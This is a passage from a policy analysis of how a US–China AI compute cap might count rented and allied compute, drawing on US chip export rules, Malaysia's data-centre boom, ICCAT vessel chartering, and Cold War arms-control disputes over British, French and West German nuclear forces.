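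The Bureau requires a separate licence for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries because it believes chips are more likely to leak to China from there. Exporters who use the exemption for American-owned buyers must file reports, which are monthly according to Stan. The exemption applies only to the country licence. Oracle could bring chips into Johor without that licence, but its suppliers would still need permission if they knew the chips were for a large Chinese tenant.

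### A one-sided control

The rule is an export control that restricts what Chinese companies may rent and leaves American companies free to rent anywhere. It sets no national total, and China had no part in writing it. A treaty would have to make the rule apply to both countries, counting OpenAI's share of Stargate UAE toward the American cap and ByteDance's share of a Johor cluster toward the Chinese one.

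The rule's most useful by-product may be information, since by late February 2027 the Commerce Department should have licence applications from data centers that serve Chinese firms. This record will be incomplete, because recommender systems need no licence and some operators will drop their Chinese customers instead of applying. Chinese negotiators also would not accept a list held only in Washington. A treaty could require both the provider's government and the tenant's government to declare each contract, so that the treaty body could look for contracts that only one of them declared.

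A use rule also fits poorly with current US policy. If the licence requirement works as intended, Chinese rentals abroad will shrink to small deals, recommender systems and whatever the Bureau approves. China's total by use would then fall toward its total by location, and the choice of rule would hardly matter. American negotiators also could not reasonably ask China to reserve part of its cap for rentals while refusing to let Chinese companies rent.

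This suggests a possible bargain, though it is only an inference. China could agree to count rentals against its cap, and the United States could stop requiring licences for rentals that both sides had declared. Washington would get a limit on total Chinese compute and information about where it is, and in return Beijing would get access to better chips than its own industry makes. However, US officials want to keep the best chips out of Chinese hands for reasons unrelated to total compute, including military use, and a cap would not address those concerns.

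### The Remote Access Security Act and identity checks

The November rule still applies to shipments and transfers of hardware outside the United States, so on its face it does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would close this gap by giving the Commerce Department authority over remote access. The department could then require a licence for a login from Shanghai, much as it does for a shipment there. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 and sent it to the Senate. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but never passed the Senate.

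The bill matters for a cap because it would regulate access to compute wherever the machine is, which is the basic idea of the use rule. It would also bring American data centers into the count. Any consistent version of the rule has to include them, because a cluster in Virginia gives a Chinese firm the same computing power as one in Johor.

Both the rule and the bill depend on cloud companies knowing their customers. Laws against money laundering have required this of banks for decades, but cloud companies have operated with much lighter checks, often asking small customers only for a credit card. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. It had not adopted the proposal when the administration changed a year later. The January 2026 licence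 terms for chip sales to China do require buyers to screen their customers.

Identity checks work best on the largest customers, which matter most to a cap. A customer renting 30,000 chips for three years negotiates in person, and the provider's lenders will want to know who is going to pay. The November rule calls for data centers to identify who owns and controls these customers. An honest provider can usually do that quickly for Tencent. It is harder for a new company with a Singapore address and a large advance payment, and a billion-dollar contract gives the provider a reason not to investigate closely.

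### Malaysia's reaction

Malaysia has more to lose from the rule than most countries. According to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), the country's 117 data centers, many of them not yet built, have a combined maximum power demand of about 23,500 MW, and the sector attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in the first nine months of 2026. At 800 H100e per megawatt, that would power almost 19 million H100e, nearly the world's entire stock at the end of 2025. Much of the 23,500 MW must therefore be for ordinary servers or for data centers that may never be built.

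A former manager of a Malaysian data center project explained to Mustaffa how such figures arise. Operators sign up for large amounts of electricity to fix the price, with half of the capacity reserved for Chinese clients, and accept that they may pay a penalty if the clients do not come. The manager thought that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia might not happen because of the American rule. A use count should therefore include a reservation only from the day the chips are running, since China's total would otherwise include data centers that have not been built.

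The rule is only one cause of the trouble. Investigations into smuggling had already frightened lenders. Three days before the rule appeared, bankers said that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centers had stopped, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026).

Malaysia's government first responded by cooperating. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on November 18 that data center operators should comply with the US chip rules (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). But he also asked Washington to clarify what the rules mean for data center services to third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). Singapore was more reserved and said it was studying the details (Garekar, *Singapore studying new US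 rules on AI chip exports*, 2026).

By December Malaysia was less accommodating. Johari told parliament on December 1 that the authorities could not enforce the rule "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", and asked the United States for a list of importers. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that Malaysia would reject conditions that kept China or other countries from investing there, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). On December 6 Anwar called the situation quite worrying but under control, and assigned two ministers to assess the damage, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026).

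If, as Johari complained, the government of one of Asia's main data center hubs does not know who imports AI chips, it cannot yet reliably count compute by location, let alone by tenant. Exporters and the US government have better records of the shipments, while cloud companies know who rents the machines.

Malaysia might nevertheless prefer a use rule to the present arrangement. The United States was its largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit, but China invested around 38 billion. If rented compute counted against the tenant's home state, Malaysia could serve customers from both countries without taking sides. It would still have to let inspectors examine the providers' records.

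### How much is rented compute worth?

The argument for counting rentals is that a tenant gets nearly everything an owner gets. It chooses the program and keeps the result. A language model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte. The tenant can copy it to Shanghai over a 10-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes, and after that the provider can no longer withhold the model. If the treaty ignored rentals, China could stay at its cap at home and train its largest models in Johor.

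China could answer that rented chips are worth less than its own, because a provider can close an account in minutes. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended the email and other services of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Nayara, which had broken no Indian law, went to court, and Microsoft restored the services about a week later. Chinese planners will have noticed that an American provider cut off an Indian customer because of EU sanctions.

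Tenants are also easier to watch. The provider sees how many chips a customer is running and how much data moves between them, and can often tell from the pattern whether the customer is training a model or using one to answer questions. The provider can also move customers to other machines within hours, so a tenant can never be sure of keeping a particular cluster. A Chinese negotiator could fairly say that rented compute should not count against China's cap as a chip in Inner Mongolia does, because a foreign company can observe it and turn it off in a crisis.

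The power to cut off a tenant is most valuable when somebody uses it early, and governments tend to be slow. The American rule gave existing services 90 days. In that time the Chinese tenant of the example cluster could finish a very large training run. If its 50,000 H100e achieved 40% of their rated speed, they would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations:

50,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10^26.

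That is about 300 times the MIRI draft treaty's limit on a single training run. A cut-off would stop the tenant from using those chips to run the finished model or train the next one, but the tenant would still have the model.

As with the Gulf clusters, how to count rented compute depends on the cap's purpose. Published proposals for AI agreements are mostly meant to stop anyone from training dangerous models, and a tenant can train one just as an owner can. This favours counting rentals in full, though not overwhelmingly.

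### Chartered tuna boats

International fisheries regulators have dealt with a similar question. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) gives its members yearly catch quotas for several species. A boat's catch normally counts against the quota of its flag state, the country where it is registered. But a country with a quota and too few boats can charter foreign ones, and then someone has to decide which country's quota the catch counts against.

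Under ICCAT's 2013 recommendation on vessel chartering, a chartered boat's catch counts against the chartering state's quota. As far as possible, the boat may not use its flag state's quota during the charter, and it may not fish under two charters at once. Both states must be within ICCAT's system and ensure that the boat obeys the rules. They also tell the commission about the arrangement so that the catch appears in exactly one national report.

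This treatment of charters is close to a use rule. The owner's home state corresponds to the flag state and the tenant's to the chartering state. In the example cluster, 50,000 H100e would move from the American total to the Chinese one for the length of the contract and then back. The ban on overlapping charters would become a rule that no chip may count under two contracts at once. Published work on compute caps has not made this comparison, so applying it here is an inference.

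The analogy is weaker for inspection, because a charter normally takes the whole boat and officials can weigh the catch when it lands, while a cloud provider can divide one building among hundreds of customers and reassign the space overnight. INF Tech's racks and Tencent's cluster resemble charters, since one customer takes a large, identifiable block for a long time, but a thousand small accounts do not. The treaty could apply the charter rule to large reservations and count the rest toward the owner's home state, which would spare inspectors most of the paperwork.

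Both states in an ICCAT charter also belong to its system, so the commission's rules cover the boat's catch before, during and after the charter. A US–Chinese treaty would lack this advantage because Indonesia, Indosat's home state, would have no compute cap. INF Tech's 5,800 H100e would count toward China's total during the contract. Once it ended, they would count toward neither the US nor the Chinese total, although the racks would still be running in Indonesia.

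## The Soviet demand to count British and French nuclear forces

If Chinese negotiators asked to count the compute of America's allies, they would be repeating a demand the Soviet Union made about nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s. America's NATO allies Britain and France had their own nuclear missiles that could hit Soviet cities. Soviet negotiators wanted those missiles counted on the American side, or a larger Soviet allowance to offset them. The United States never openly agreed to either.

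### Submarines in SALT I

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in 1969. Their first round led to the Interim Agreement of May 26, 1972, a five-year limit on American and Soviet long-range missile launchers. *Interim Agreement* (1972), a transcript from the Federation of American Scientists, includes the statements the two delegations put on record during the talks.

On May 17 the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, announced that his government would accept up to 50 modern missile submarines with up to 800 launchers for the United States and its NATO allies together. The United States had 41 such submarines with 656 launchers. That left the allies 9 submarines and 144 launchers, which fit the British and French programmes. Britain had four missile submarines, France was working towards five, and each boat carried 16 missiles. Semenov added that if the allies had more submarines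 than were in service or under construction at signing, the Soviet Union would have the right to a matching increase.

Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, replied on May 24 that the United States did not accept this reasoning. Both sides repeated their statements on May 26. A unilateral statement creates no right under a treaty if the other side rejects it, so the Soviet Union had only put its claim on the record.

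The agreement did, however, allow the Soviet Union more submarines than the United States.

| | United States | Soviet Union | Soviet lead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Submarine launchers in service or under construction | 656 | 740 | 84 |
| Launchers each side could add by scrapping older ones | 54 | 210 | 156 |
| Ceiling on submarine launchers | 710 | 950 | 240 |
| Ceiling on modern submarines | 44 | 62 | 18 |

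Some have read this gap as tacit compensation for the allied submarines. Semenov encouraged that reading by saying that the agreement "only partially compensates" for the imbalance in missile submarines. But he was also complaining about American submarine bases abroad, which put US boats closer to their patrol areas, and he wanted a later treaty to close them.

The numbers also have a simpler explanation. Both ceilings counted the launchers a country already had or was building, plus replacements for old ones. The Soviet Union had more old launchers to trade in and was building much faster. According to *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing papers, Soviet shipyards were producing eight or nine missile submarines a year, while the next American class could not appear before 1978. At that rate the Soviet Union could have added 40 submarines in five years, so a ceiling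 of 62 was a real restraint. The United States was ahead in warheads and heavy bombers, which the agreement did not limit. The record therefore shows that Moscow asked for compensation, but it contains no sign that Washington agreed to give any.

Many in Congress disliked the unequal ceilings, whatever the reason for them. When Congress approved the agreement, it adopted an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson asking that no future treaty leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. After that, a treaty that openly compensated the Soviets for British and French forces would have had trouble winning ratification.

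### American aircraft and the non-circumvention clause

Soviet negotiators also objected to American forward-based systems, the term both sides used for nuclear-armed aircraft at European bases and on carriers near Europe. As Russian Life (2007) recounts, the Soviet delegation wanted SALT to cover any weapon that could reach the other side's territory. That definition would have included the American aircraft but left out Soviet medium-range missiles aimed at Western Europe, because they could not reach the United States. The Americans answered that SALT was about intercontinental weapons, and that their aircraft offset the Soviet missiles and bombers threatening their allies.

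The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, gave way on this in late 1974. At Vladivostok that November, he told President Ford that he and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had argued over forward-based systems in earlier talks and "finally agreed to leave that issue aside", according to the American record of the meeting, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. An American study of superpower summits, now at the Reagan Library, lists this among the significant Soviet concessions at Vladivostok, where the two leaders agreed on equal totals of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers. The British government welcomed the result and noted that it would not affect American nuclear forces in Europe or those of third countries.

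The Soviets could not get allied forces counted, so they tried to stop the United States from strengthening them. They worried mainly about the cruise missile, a small pilotless aircraft that NATO countries might have bought or copied. The Ford Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) has separate articles on non-circumvention and non-transfer. A non-transfer article would have banned each side from giving weapons covered by the treaty to other states. When President Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II on June 18, 1979, only the non-circumvention article remained. In Article XII, which FAS reproduces, each party promised not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner".

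This is a non-circumvention clause. It is broad because it does not list any forbidden acts, but that also makes it weak, since selling a missile to an ally could count as either circumvention or ordinary cooperation. The Heritage Foundation's *European Reactions to SALT II* reports that European governments had worried since at least December 1977 about losing access to American cruise-missile technology, and that Washington and Moscow read the clause differently. After the signing, the United States assured its allies that existing cooperation would continue. A year later it agreed to sell Britain its new Trident submarine missiles.

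Nobody settled which reading was right. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate on January 3, 1980 to delay its debate on the treaty, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The Senate never approved it. Carter announced that the United States would comply anyway, but the treaty was not in force, so Moscow could not use it to challenge the Trident sale.

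### Andropov's offer of 162 missiles

The dispute was most serious in the INF talks of the 1980s, which concerned missiles that could cross Europe but not the Atlantic. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads. NATO decided in 1979 to station 572 American missiles in Western Europe, starting at the end of 1983, unless negotiations made them unnecessary. In 1981 President Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which he would cancel the 572 missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all its intermediate-range missiles.

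The Soviet Union counter-proposed limiting each side to 300 medium-range missiles and aircraft in Europe, with British and French forces counted in NATO's 300. On December 16, 1982, Deputy Press Secretary Speakes dismissed this as an old position that would preserve a Soviet monopoly (*Statement by Deputy Press Secretary Speakes on United States-Soviet Union Negotiations*, 1982).

Five days later Yuri Andropov, who had succeeded Brezhnev that November, offered more specifically to keep in Europe "only as many missiles as are kept there by Britain and France". *Sixtieth Anniversary of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (Andropov, 1983), the printed text of the speech, gives no figure. Andropov gave one in an interview with the West German magazine *Der Spiegel*, and the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations circulated the interview there in April 1983 (Troyanovsky, *Letter dated 27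 April 1983*). Each side would have 162 missiles and 138 medium-range aircraft, which add up to the earlier ceiling of 300.

Britain had 64 submarine missiles, and France had 80 on submarines and 18 in silos on land:

64 + 80 + 18 = 162.

NATO's share of the missiles would therefore have been entirely British and French. The table shows how many missiles each proposal would have allowed in Europe.

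| Outcome | Soviet | American | British and French |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Andropov's offer | 162 | 0 | 162 |
| Reagan's zero option | 0 | 0 | 162 |
| No agreement | about 250 or more | up to 572 | 162 |

Time's *Communists* puts the number of Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe at 250. By that count, Andropov was offering to cut them by about a third. He also promised further cuts if Britain and France reduced their own forces.

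Washington rejected the offer outright. On December 22 the British Foreign Secretary, Francis Pym, told the House of Commons that the talks rested on parity between the United States and the Soviet Union (Hansard, 1982). In the House of Lords the same day, his deputy, Lord Belstead, objected to a "substantial and continuing Soviet monopoly" of longer-range land-based missiles in Europe (Hansard, 1982). He said the Soviet Union would scrap its oldest missiles and reduce its SS-20s to the number of British and French missiles. France also refused to let the superpowers bargain over its missiles.

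In 1983 Andropov offered to count warheads instead of missiles. Time's *Diplomacy* reported that this made the Soviet position seem more flexible but left the demand about British and French forces unchanged. It might even have made the demand harder to accept. Time asked whether the real purpose was to prevent Britain and France from modernising. Britain's future Trident missiles could carry up to eight warheads each, so 64 of them could have carried 512. A fixed ceiling on warheads would have left NATO no room for them, while a ceiling that rose with the British and French total would have entitled the Soviet Union to another warhead for each one Britain added.

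### Two ideas of equality

Andropov argued that British and French warheads should count because they could hit the Soviet Union, and a Soviet city would suffer as much from a French warhead as from an American one. He told *Der Spiegel* that Britain and France had more than 400 warheads aimed at the Soviet Union and its allies. He was willing to accept Western governments' description of these as a deterrent, but asked why the Soviet Union should not then have a deterrent "exactly equal in size".

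He scorned the claim that the British and French missiles were independent. Both countries belonged to NATO and openly aimed their weapons at the Soviet Union, and France also supported the deployment of American missiles. He complained that NATO's governments presented that deployment as a decision of the whole alliance, yet refused to count the British and French missiles as part of the alliance's forces.

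This was a fair point, though more accurate about Britain than about France. Britain bought its missiles from the United States and assigned its submarines to NATO, although it could withdraw them when its supreme national interests were at stake. France built its own missiles and had left NATO's integrated military command in 1966. In both countries, however, the national leader decided whether to fire, and the American president could not order or forbid a launch.

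British and French leaders drew the opposite conclusion from that independence. Their missiles were a last resort, meant to ensure their own countries' survival. A French president would be unlikely to fire them in defence of West Germany, because the Soviet reply could destroy France. British and French missiles therefore could not reassure West Germany, Italy or the Netherlands about the SS-20s as American missiles might, and substituting them for American missiles would have left those countries worse protected.

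Andropov's 1982 request for an equal deterrent also left out most of what the Soviet Union already had. SALT I allowed it 950 submarine missiles, and Britain and France had 144, or 15% as many. The Soviet Union also had well over a thousand land-based intercontinental missiles that could hit London and Paris. Semenov had already cited the same two submarine fleets in 1972 to argue for compensation. A Soviet negotiator could have replied that the equal ceilings of SALT II had since cancelled any advantage the 1972 agreement gave the Soviet Union.

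Western governments also pointed out that a treaty between two states cannot bind a third. This was legally correct but did not quite answer the Soviet proposal, which required no signature from Britain or France. Andropov wanted their 162 missiles to use up NATO's allowance, so that the United States could deploy none of its own. In practice the proposal would also have affected the two allies. Any new French missile would have put NATO over its quota, breaking an agreement that France had not signed, and Washington would have been under pressure to stop it.

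The deepest disagreement was over whose arsenal the Soviet Union should match. Suppose the United States has *A* missiles, its allies have *B* and the Soviet Union has *S*. Moscow wanted *S* = *A* + *B*, which would give it *B* more missiles than the United States. Washington wanted *S* = *A*, which would leave the Soviet Union with *B* fewer than the Western alliance. Both demands can be met only if *B* is zero.

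Under Andropov's offer, the Soviet Union would have had 162 missiles, the United States none, Britain 64 and France 98. The Soviet Union would have matched the other three combined and outnumbered each one. Whether that is equality depends on whether the three would fight together, which nobody could promise or rule out. The Soviet position made sense for a country planning for the worst case, but if every country insisted on matching all its possible enemies combined, no set of limits could satisfy them all.

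American planners later faced the same problem of having more than one nuclear adversary. In 2023 a bipartisan commission used reasoning similar to Andropov's when it advised Congress that US nuclear forces had to be able to deter Russia and China together.

### How the Soviet Union dropped the demand

Soviet negotiators walked out of the INF talks in November 1983, when the first American missiles arrived. Talks resumed in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. He gave up the demand in steps, so its end can be dated to either 1986 or 1987.

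| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 1985 | Gorbachev proposes direct talks with Britain and France about their forces. Both decline. |
| January 15, 1986 | He proposes to eliminate Soviet and American medium-range missiles in Europe. Britain and France would keep theirs but promise not to build up, and the United States would not transfer missiles to other countries. |
| October 11–12, 1986 | At the Reykjavik summit he drops the condition about British and French forces, but ties the whole offer to limits on American missile defence. |
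| February 28, 1987 | He separates the medium-range missiles from the other subjects, so the concession no longer depends on missile defence. |
| December 8, 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the INF Treaty. |

In January 1986 the Soviet Union stopped asking to be allowed missiles to match the British and French ones, and that October it stopped asking for a freeze on British and French missiles. The concession became usable only in February 1987. *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It* opens its history of the treaty with the signing ceremony that December.

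Gorbachev postponed the question of British and French forces but still held that they should count. His January 1986 plan for abolishing nuclear weapons had the other nuclear powers joining from 1990, after the United States and the Soviet Union had begun their cuts. President François Mitterrand had told the United Nations in 1983 that France could take part once the superpowers had reduced their arsenals far enough and other conditions were met, and Margaret Thatcher's government had taken a similar position.

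The final terms were close to Reagan's zero option, and harsher for the Soviet Union than what Andropov had offered. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, while Britain and France kept all of theirs. The Soviet Union most likely accepted these terms because the alternative had become worse. In 1982 Andropov could still hope that protests in Western Europe would stop the American deployment. By 1986 the American missiles were in place, and some could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Removing them mattered more to Gorbachev than matching 162 British and French missiles that the Soviet Union had tolerated for years.

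### West Germany's 72 Pershings

One allied force did become part of the settlement. West Germany had 72 Pershing 1a missiles, deployed in the 1960s. Gassert's *West German Politics, the INF Treaty, and the Popular Dynamics of Peace* describes them as ageing fast and losing their military value by the mid-1980s, though they still mattered as a symbol. In 1987 the superpowers extended their planned ban to missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres, and the Pershing 1a fell within that range.

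West Germany owned the missiles and launchers and based them on its soil, while American soldiers kept the nuclear warheads. The West Germans could not fire a nuclear missile unless the US president released the warhead, and the Americans needed the West German missile to deliver it. The weapons were therefore German if classified by ownership or location, but American if classified by control of the warhead.

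Soviet negotiators wanted the treaty to include West Germany's Pershing missiles, or at least their American warheads, according to The Christian Science Monitor. A senior adviser to Chancellor Helmut Kohl told the paper that including such a cooperative system was unacceptable to both Bonn and Washington. In July a West German defence ministry spokesman said that the country would keep the missiles as long as it faced superior Soviet conventional forces (Los Angeles Times, *The World*, 1987). Jürgen Todenhöfer, the disarmament spokesman of Kohl's party, complained that Moscow had raised the issue of the Pershings only once an agreement looked likely.

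The American position had two parts that were hard to reconcile. Phyllis Oakley, a State Department spokeswoman, said that the future of the missiles was not negotiable with the Soviet Union because they belonged to an ally. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Would Withdraw Warheads but Is Vague on Their Fate* reported that she also said the warheads "are controlled by us, and always have been". If control had been the test, the warheads would already have been a proper subject for a bilateral treaty.

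Kohl ended the argument on August 26, 1987, by declaring that West Germany would not modernise the Pershings and would eventually dismantle them, provided that the two superpowers eliminated all their own missiles in both range classes, agreed on how to verify this, brought the treaty into force and kept to its timetable. The White House supported him in a statement that day and repeated that the decision about the missiles was West Germany's to make in consultation with NATO (Reagan Library, 1987). Oakley later confirmed that the United States would withdraw the warheads once the missiles were gone, but would not say whether it would destroy them.

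The settlement let all sides keep a principle, since the treaty stayed bilateral, West Germany gave up the missiles by its own decision, and the Soviet Union got them removed. The treaty listed the Pershing 1a among the American missile types to be eliminated but did not mention the 72 that West Germany owned. But its elimination rules covered American re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads, once they were released from existing programmes of cooperation.

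Moscow had to accept a conditional political promise from West Germany, which had signed nothing with it. The promise was credible mainly because West Germany held the missiles but the United States controlled their warheads. If a later chancellor had changed course, the United States could still have taken the warheads home, leaving West Germany with 72 missiles it could not use for a nuclear strike. It also helped that the missiles were old and Kohl was giving up little military strength. The same arrangement was not possible for Britain or France because they held their own warheads.

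### Russia's demand since New START expired

Moscow has repeated the demand several times since, most recently over what should replace New START. That treaty limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and did not count British or French forces. It did ban the transfer of strategic weapons to third countries, as the Soviets had wanted in the 1970s, but it exempted existing cooperation, so the United States could keep supplying Britain with Trident missiles.

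Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Six days later, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said Russia would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did, according to Reuters (*Russia says it won’t breach limits of expired nuclear treaty if US*, 2026). Washington never formally answered the offer, as Lewis points out in *The 700 Club* (2026).

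The United States wants the next agreement to include China. Moscow replies that if China joins, Britain and France should too, according to The Moscow Times (2026). On October 20, the state broadcaster RT (2026) reported Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov as saying that Russia would hold its talks with the Americans but that the talks could not leave out European arsenals, above all the British and French ones. On December 4, Alexei Meshkov, a senior member of the upper house of parliament and a former ambassador to France, called for counting the West's combined potential if reductions ever resume, according to the Russian news site Vesti (2026).

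These are different requests. If Britain and France joined a treaty, they could negotiate their own limits and would have to consent to them. Meshkov's sum would count their weapons as part of a single Western force, much as Andropov did, and the United States would be responsible for them. Peskov's wording is vague enough to cover either request.

Meshkov justified the demand by saying the British and French arsenals had grown while Russia and the United States were cutting theirs. That is wrong for the period since the Cold War as a whole, because both arsenals are well below their peaks, but it is closer to the truth for recent years. Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads in 2021. Vesti reported that Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, accused both countries in September 2026 of building up without transparency. France also began a programme of "advanced"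 nuclear deterrence with European partners in March 2026, which gives Russian officials a new reason to treat the French force as more than a national one.

Counting British and French forces would matter even in a modest agreement. Lewis, an arms control specialist, suggests that the United States, Russia and China each pledge to stay at or below New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. By his figures, some of them several years old, the United States has 659, Russia 540 and China about 492, so none would have to make cuts. But Britain and France each have four missile submarines with 16 launch tubes apiece, for a total of 128 tubes between them. If every tube held a missile and all of them counted as American, the US total would be 787. Both navies usually load fewer missiles, but the United States could add only 41 before reaching 700.

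The prospects for any agreement are uncertain. On November 19, 2026, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds yet to say that nuclear arms control talks would resume, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti (2026).

France has not changed its position either. In *Expiry of the New START Treaty* (2026), the French Foreign Ministry backed arms control between the nuclear states "with the largest nuclear arsenals", a group that does not include France.

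## Whether allies' compute should count toward a US or Chinese cap

An ownership rule would count American companies' clusters in Britain or Japan toward the US total, just as it would count their clusters in the Gulf. It would leave out compute that an ally both hosts and owns, such as a British university's AI machine or a Korean company's. Chinese negotiators could object that the US might get access to those machines in a crisis.

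### How much compute allies own

At the end of 2025, about 3.6 million H100e were outside the United States and China, and American companies probably operated about half of them. Everyone else, including neutral countries, had less than 2 million.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the European Union's share of high-performance AI compute below 5%. It estimates that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic. It found no large AI cluster known to be running in South Korea, Italy or Australia. Germany, Japan and France, which used to lead in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal shares by May 2025, according to Epoch AI.

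The next table lists prominent examples, mostly from 2025 announcements by the owners and Nvidia. The conversions assume that each Blackwell chip equals 2.3 to 2.5 H100e.

| Ally | Publicly backed | Privately owned |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Isambard-AI in Bristol, 5,400 H100e | Nscale's planned cluster for Microsoft, 58,000 |
| France | The H100s of the Jean Zay supercomputer, 1,500 | Mistral's planned cluster near Paris, 45,000 |
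| Japan | ABCI 3.0, 6,100 | SoftBank, over 10,000 chips |
| South Korea | Government purchases, 115,000 planned | Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver, 480,000 planned |
| Gulf states | Stargate UAE's first buildings, up to 160,000 | DataVolt's share of Oxagon, under construction |

The three research machines in Britain, France and Japan together have about 13,000 H100e, an eighth of the example cluster. Most of the larger figures are for planned compute.

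Allies' compute could matter more later. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 China will own around 15% of the world's compute, Europe 5%, and other countries, excluding the United States, 11%. Together, Europe and those other countries would then have about as much as China.

### Four tests for an ally's compute

No published proposal for a national cap explains when an ally's compute should count. The nuclear dispute and the way cloud rental works suggest four tests, but applying them to a cap is an inference.

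The most direct test is whether the capped state can decide what the chips run. Washington has no such power over Isambard-AI, which belongs to the University of Bristol. It has more influence where an American company operates an ally's chips, as OpenAI and Oracle are due to do at Stargate UAE. American and Chinese companies operate over 90% of the data centers that other organisations use for AI work, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). But Richardson and colleagues found over $10 billion of existing or planned projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator, in countries such as South Korea, Taiwan and India.

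Another test is whether the capped state's AI labs can use the compute. Nscale is British, but it planned its largest British cluster for Microsoft. A rival can also use an ally's compute, whereas the Soviet Union never had access to British missiles. Tencent rents about 34,000 H100e in Osaka from a Japanese company, so a rule that treated all Japanese compute as American would count chips that a Chinese company uses toward the US cap.

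Dependence on American chips is a much weaker test. This dependence gives Washington power over an ally's future growth, and CNAS (2026), an American think tank, argues that the current chip shortage has increased that power. But all five allies in the table depend on American chip designs, as do most other countries, so the test barely distinguishes between them. The United States also depends on its partners. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and South Korea makes much of the memory.

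Chinese negotiators could still find support for this test in American policy. Werbach (2025) observes in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that the Trump administration now understands "American AI" as AI that runs on US-controlled chips and models, wherever it is located.

The last test is whether the ally shares its models and results. A British laboratory could train a model on British chips and send a copy to the US government, which would benefit without borrowing any compute. The US and British AI safety institutes agreed in 2024 to test models together. Mistral, by contrast, has let anyone, including people in China, download many of its models, so it would make little sense to count the compute used to train them toward the US cap. Private sharing would be almost impossible to verify, because an inspector who counts chips cannot see who has a copy of a model.

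| Ally | Can Washington direct it? | Do US laboratories have access? | Does it share results with the US? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | No | Yes, through contracts | Some model testing |
| France | No | Little | Many models are public |
| Japan | No | Some, through SoftBank's ties to OpenAI | Little public evidence |
| South Korea | No | Little so far | Little public evidence |
| Gulf states | Partly, through American operators | Yes, on a large scale | Unclear |

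The case for counting foreign compute toward the US cap is strongest for the Gulf states, although the UAE has no mutual defence treaty with the United States. The case is among the weakest for France, which is a NATO member. A treaty that counted the compute of all formal allies would therefore include France and leave out the UAE. It would be better to test who directs the compute and who has access to it, which inspectors can check by reading contracts.

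China's partners would currently add very little to its total. Richardson and colleagues found eight countries where Chinese companies were the only identified operators by investment value, against 26 for American companies. Most of the Chinese operators' foreign projects were in South Asia and in African countries such as Ghana and Zambia. Russia cannot legally buy advanced American chips, and China has few of its own to spare. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Beijing could therefore propose counting allies' compute for both countries and use up almost none of its own cap.

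### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Part of the Soviet argument about British and French missiles also applies to compute. A cautious Chinese planner would assume that America's allies would help the United States in a crisis, and the allies would reply that whether to help was their decision.

But Andropov wanted to match British missiles because they could destroy Soviet cities from where they were. A data center in Bristol is a threat only if someone uses it for a dangerous task. In peacetime, most allied compute serves businesses, researchers and consumers. Even worldwide, most AI compute probably does not go to the leading AI laboratories, according to Epoch AI.

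Compute is also far easier to lend. Britain could not have handed its warheads to an American crew in an afternoon, but a cloud provider can open an account for a foreign laboratory in minutes if it has free chips. Clearing existing customers off the machines would take longer. Suppose allies lent American laboratories 1.5 million H100e for 30 days, and the chips achieved 40% of their rated speed:

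1.5 million × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10^27 operations.

That is about ten times what the Chinese tenant of the example cluster could do in the 90 days before a cut-off. The chips would be spread across many sites in several countries, so a single training run could not easily use them all. They would be more useful for running finished models or for many small experiments.

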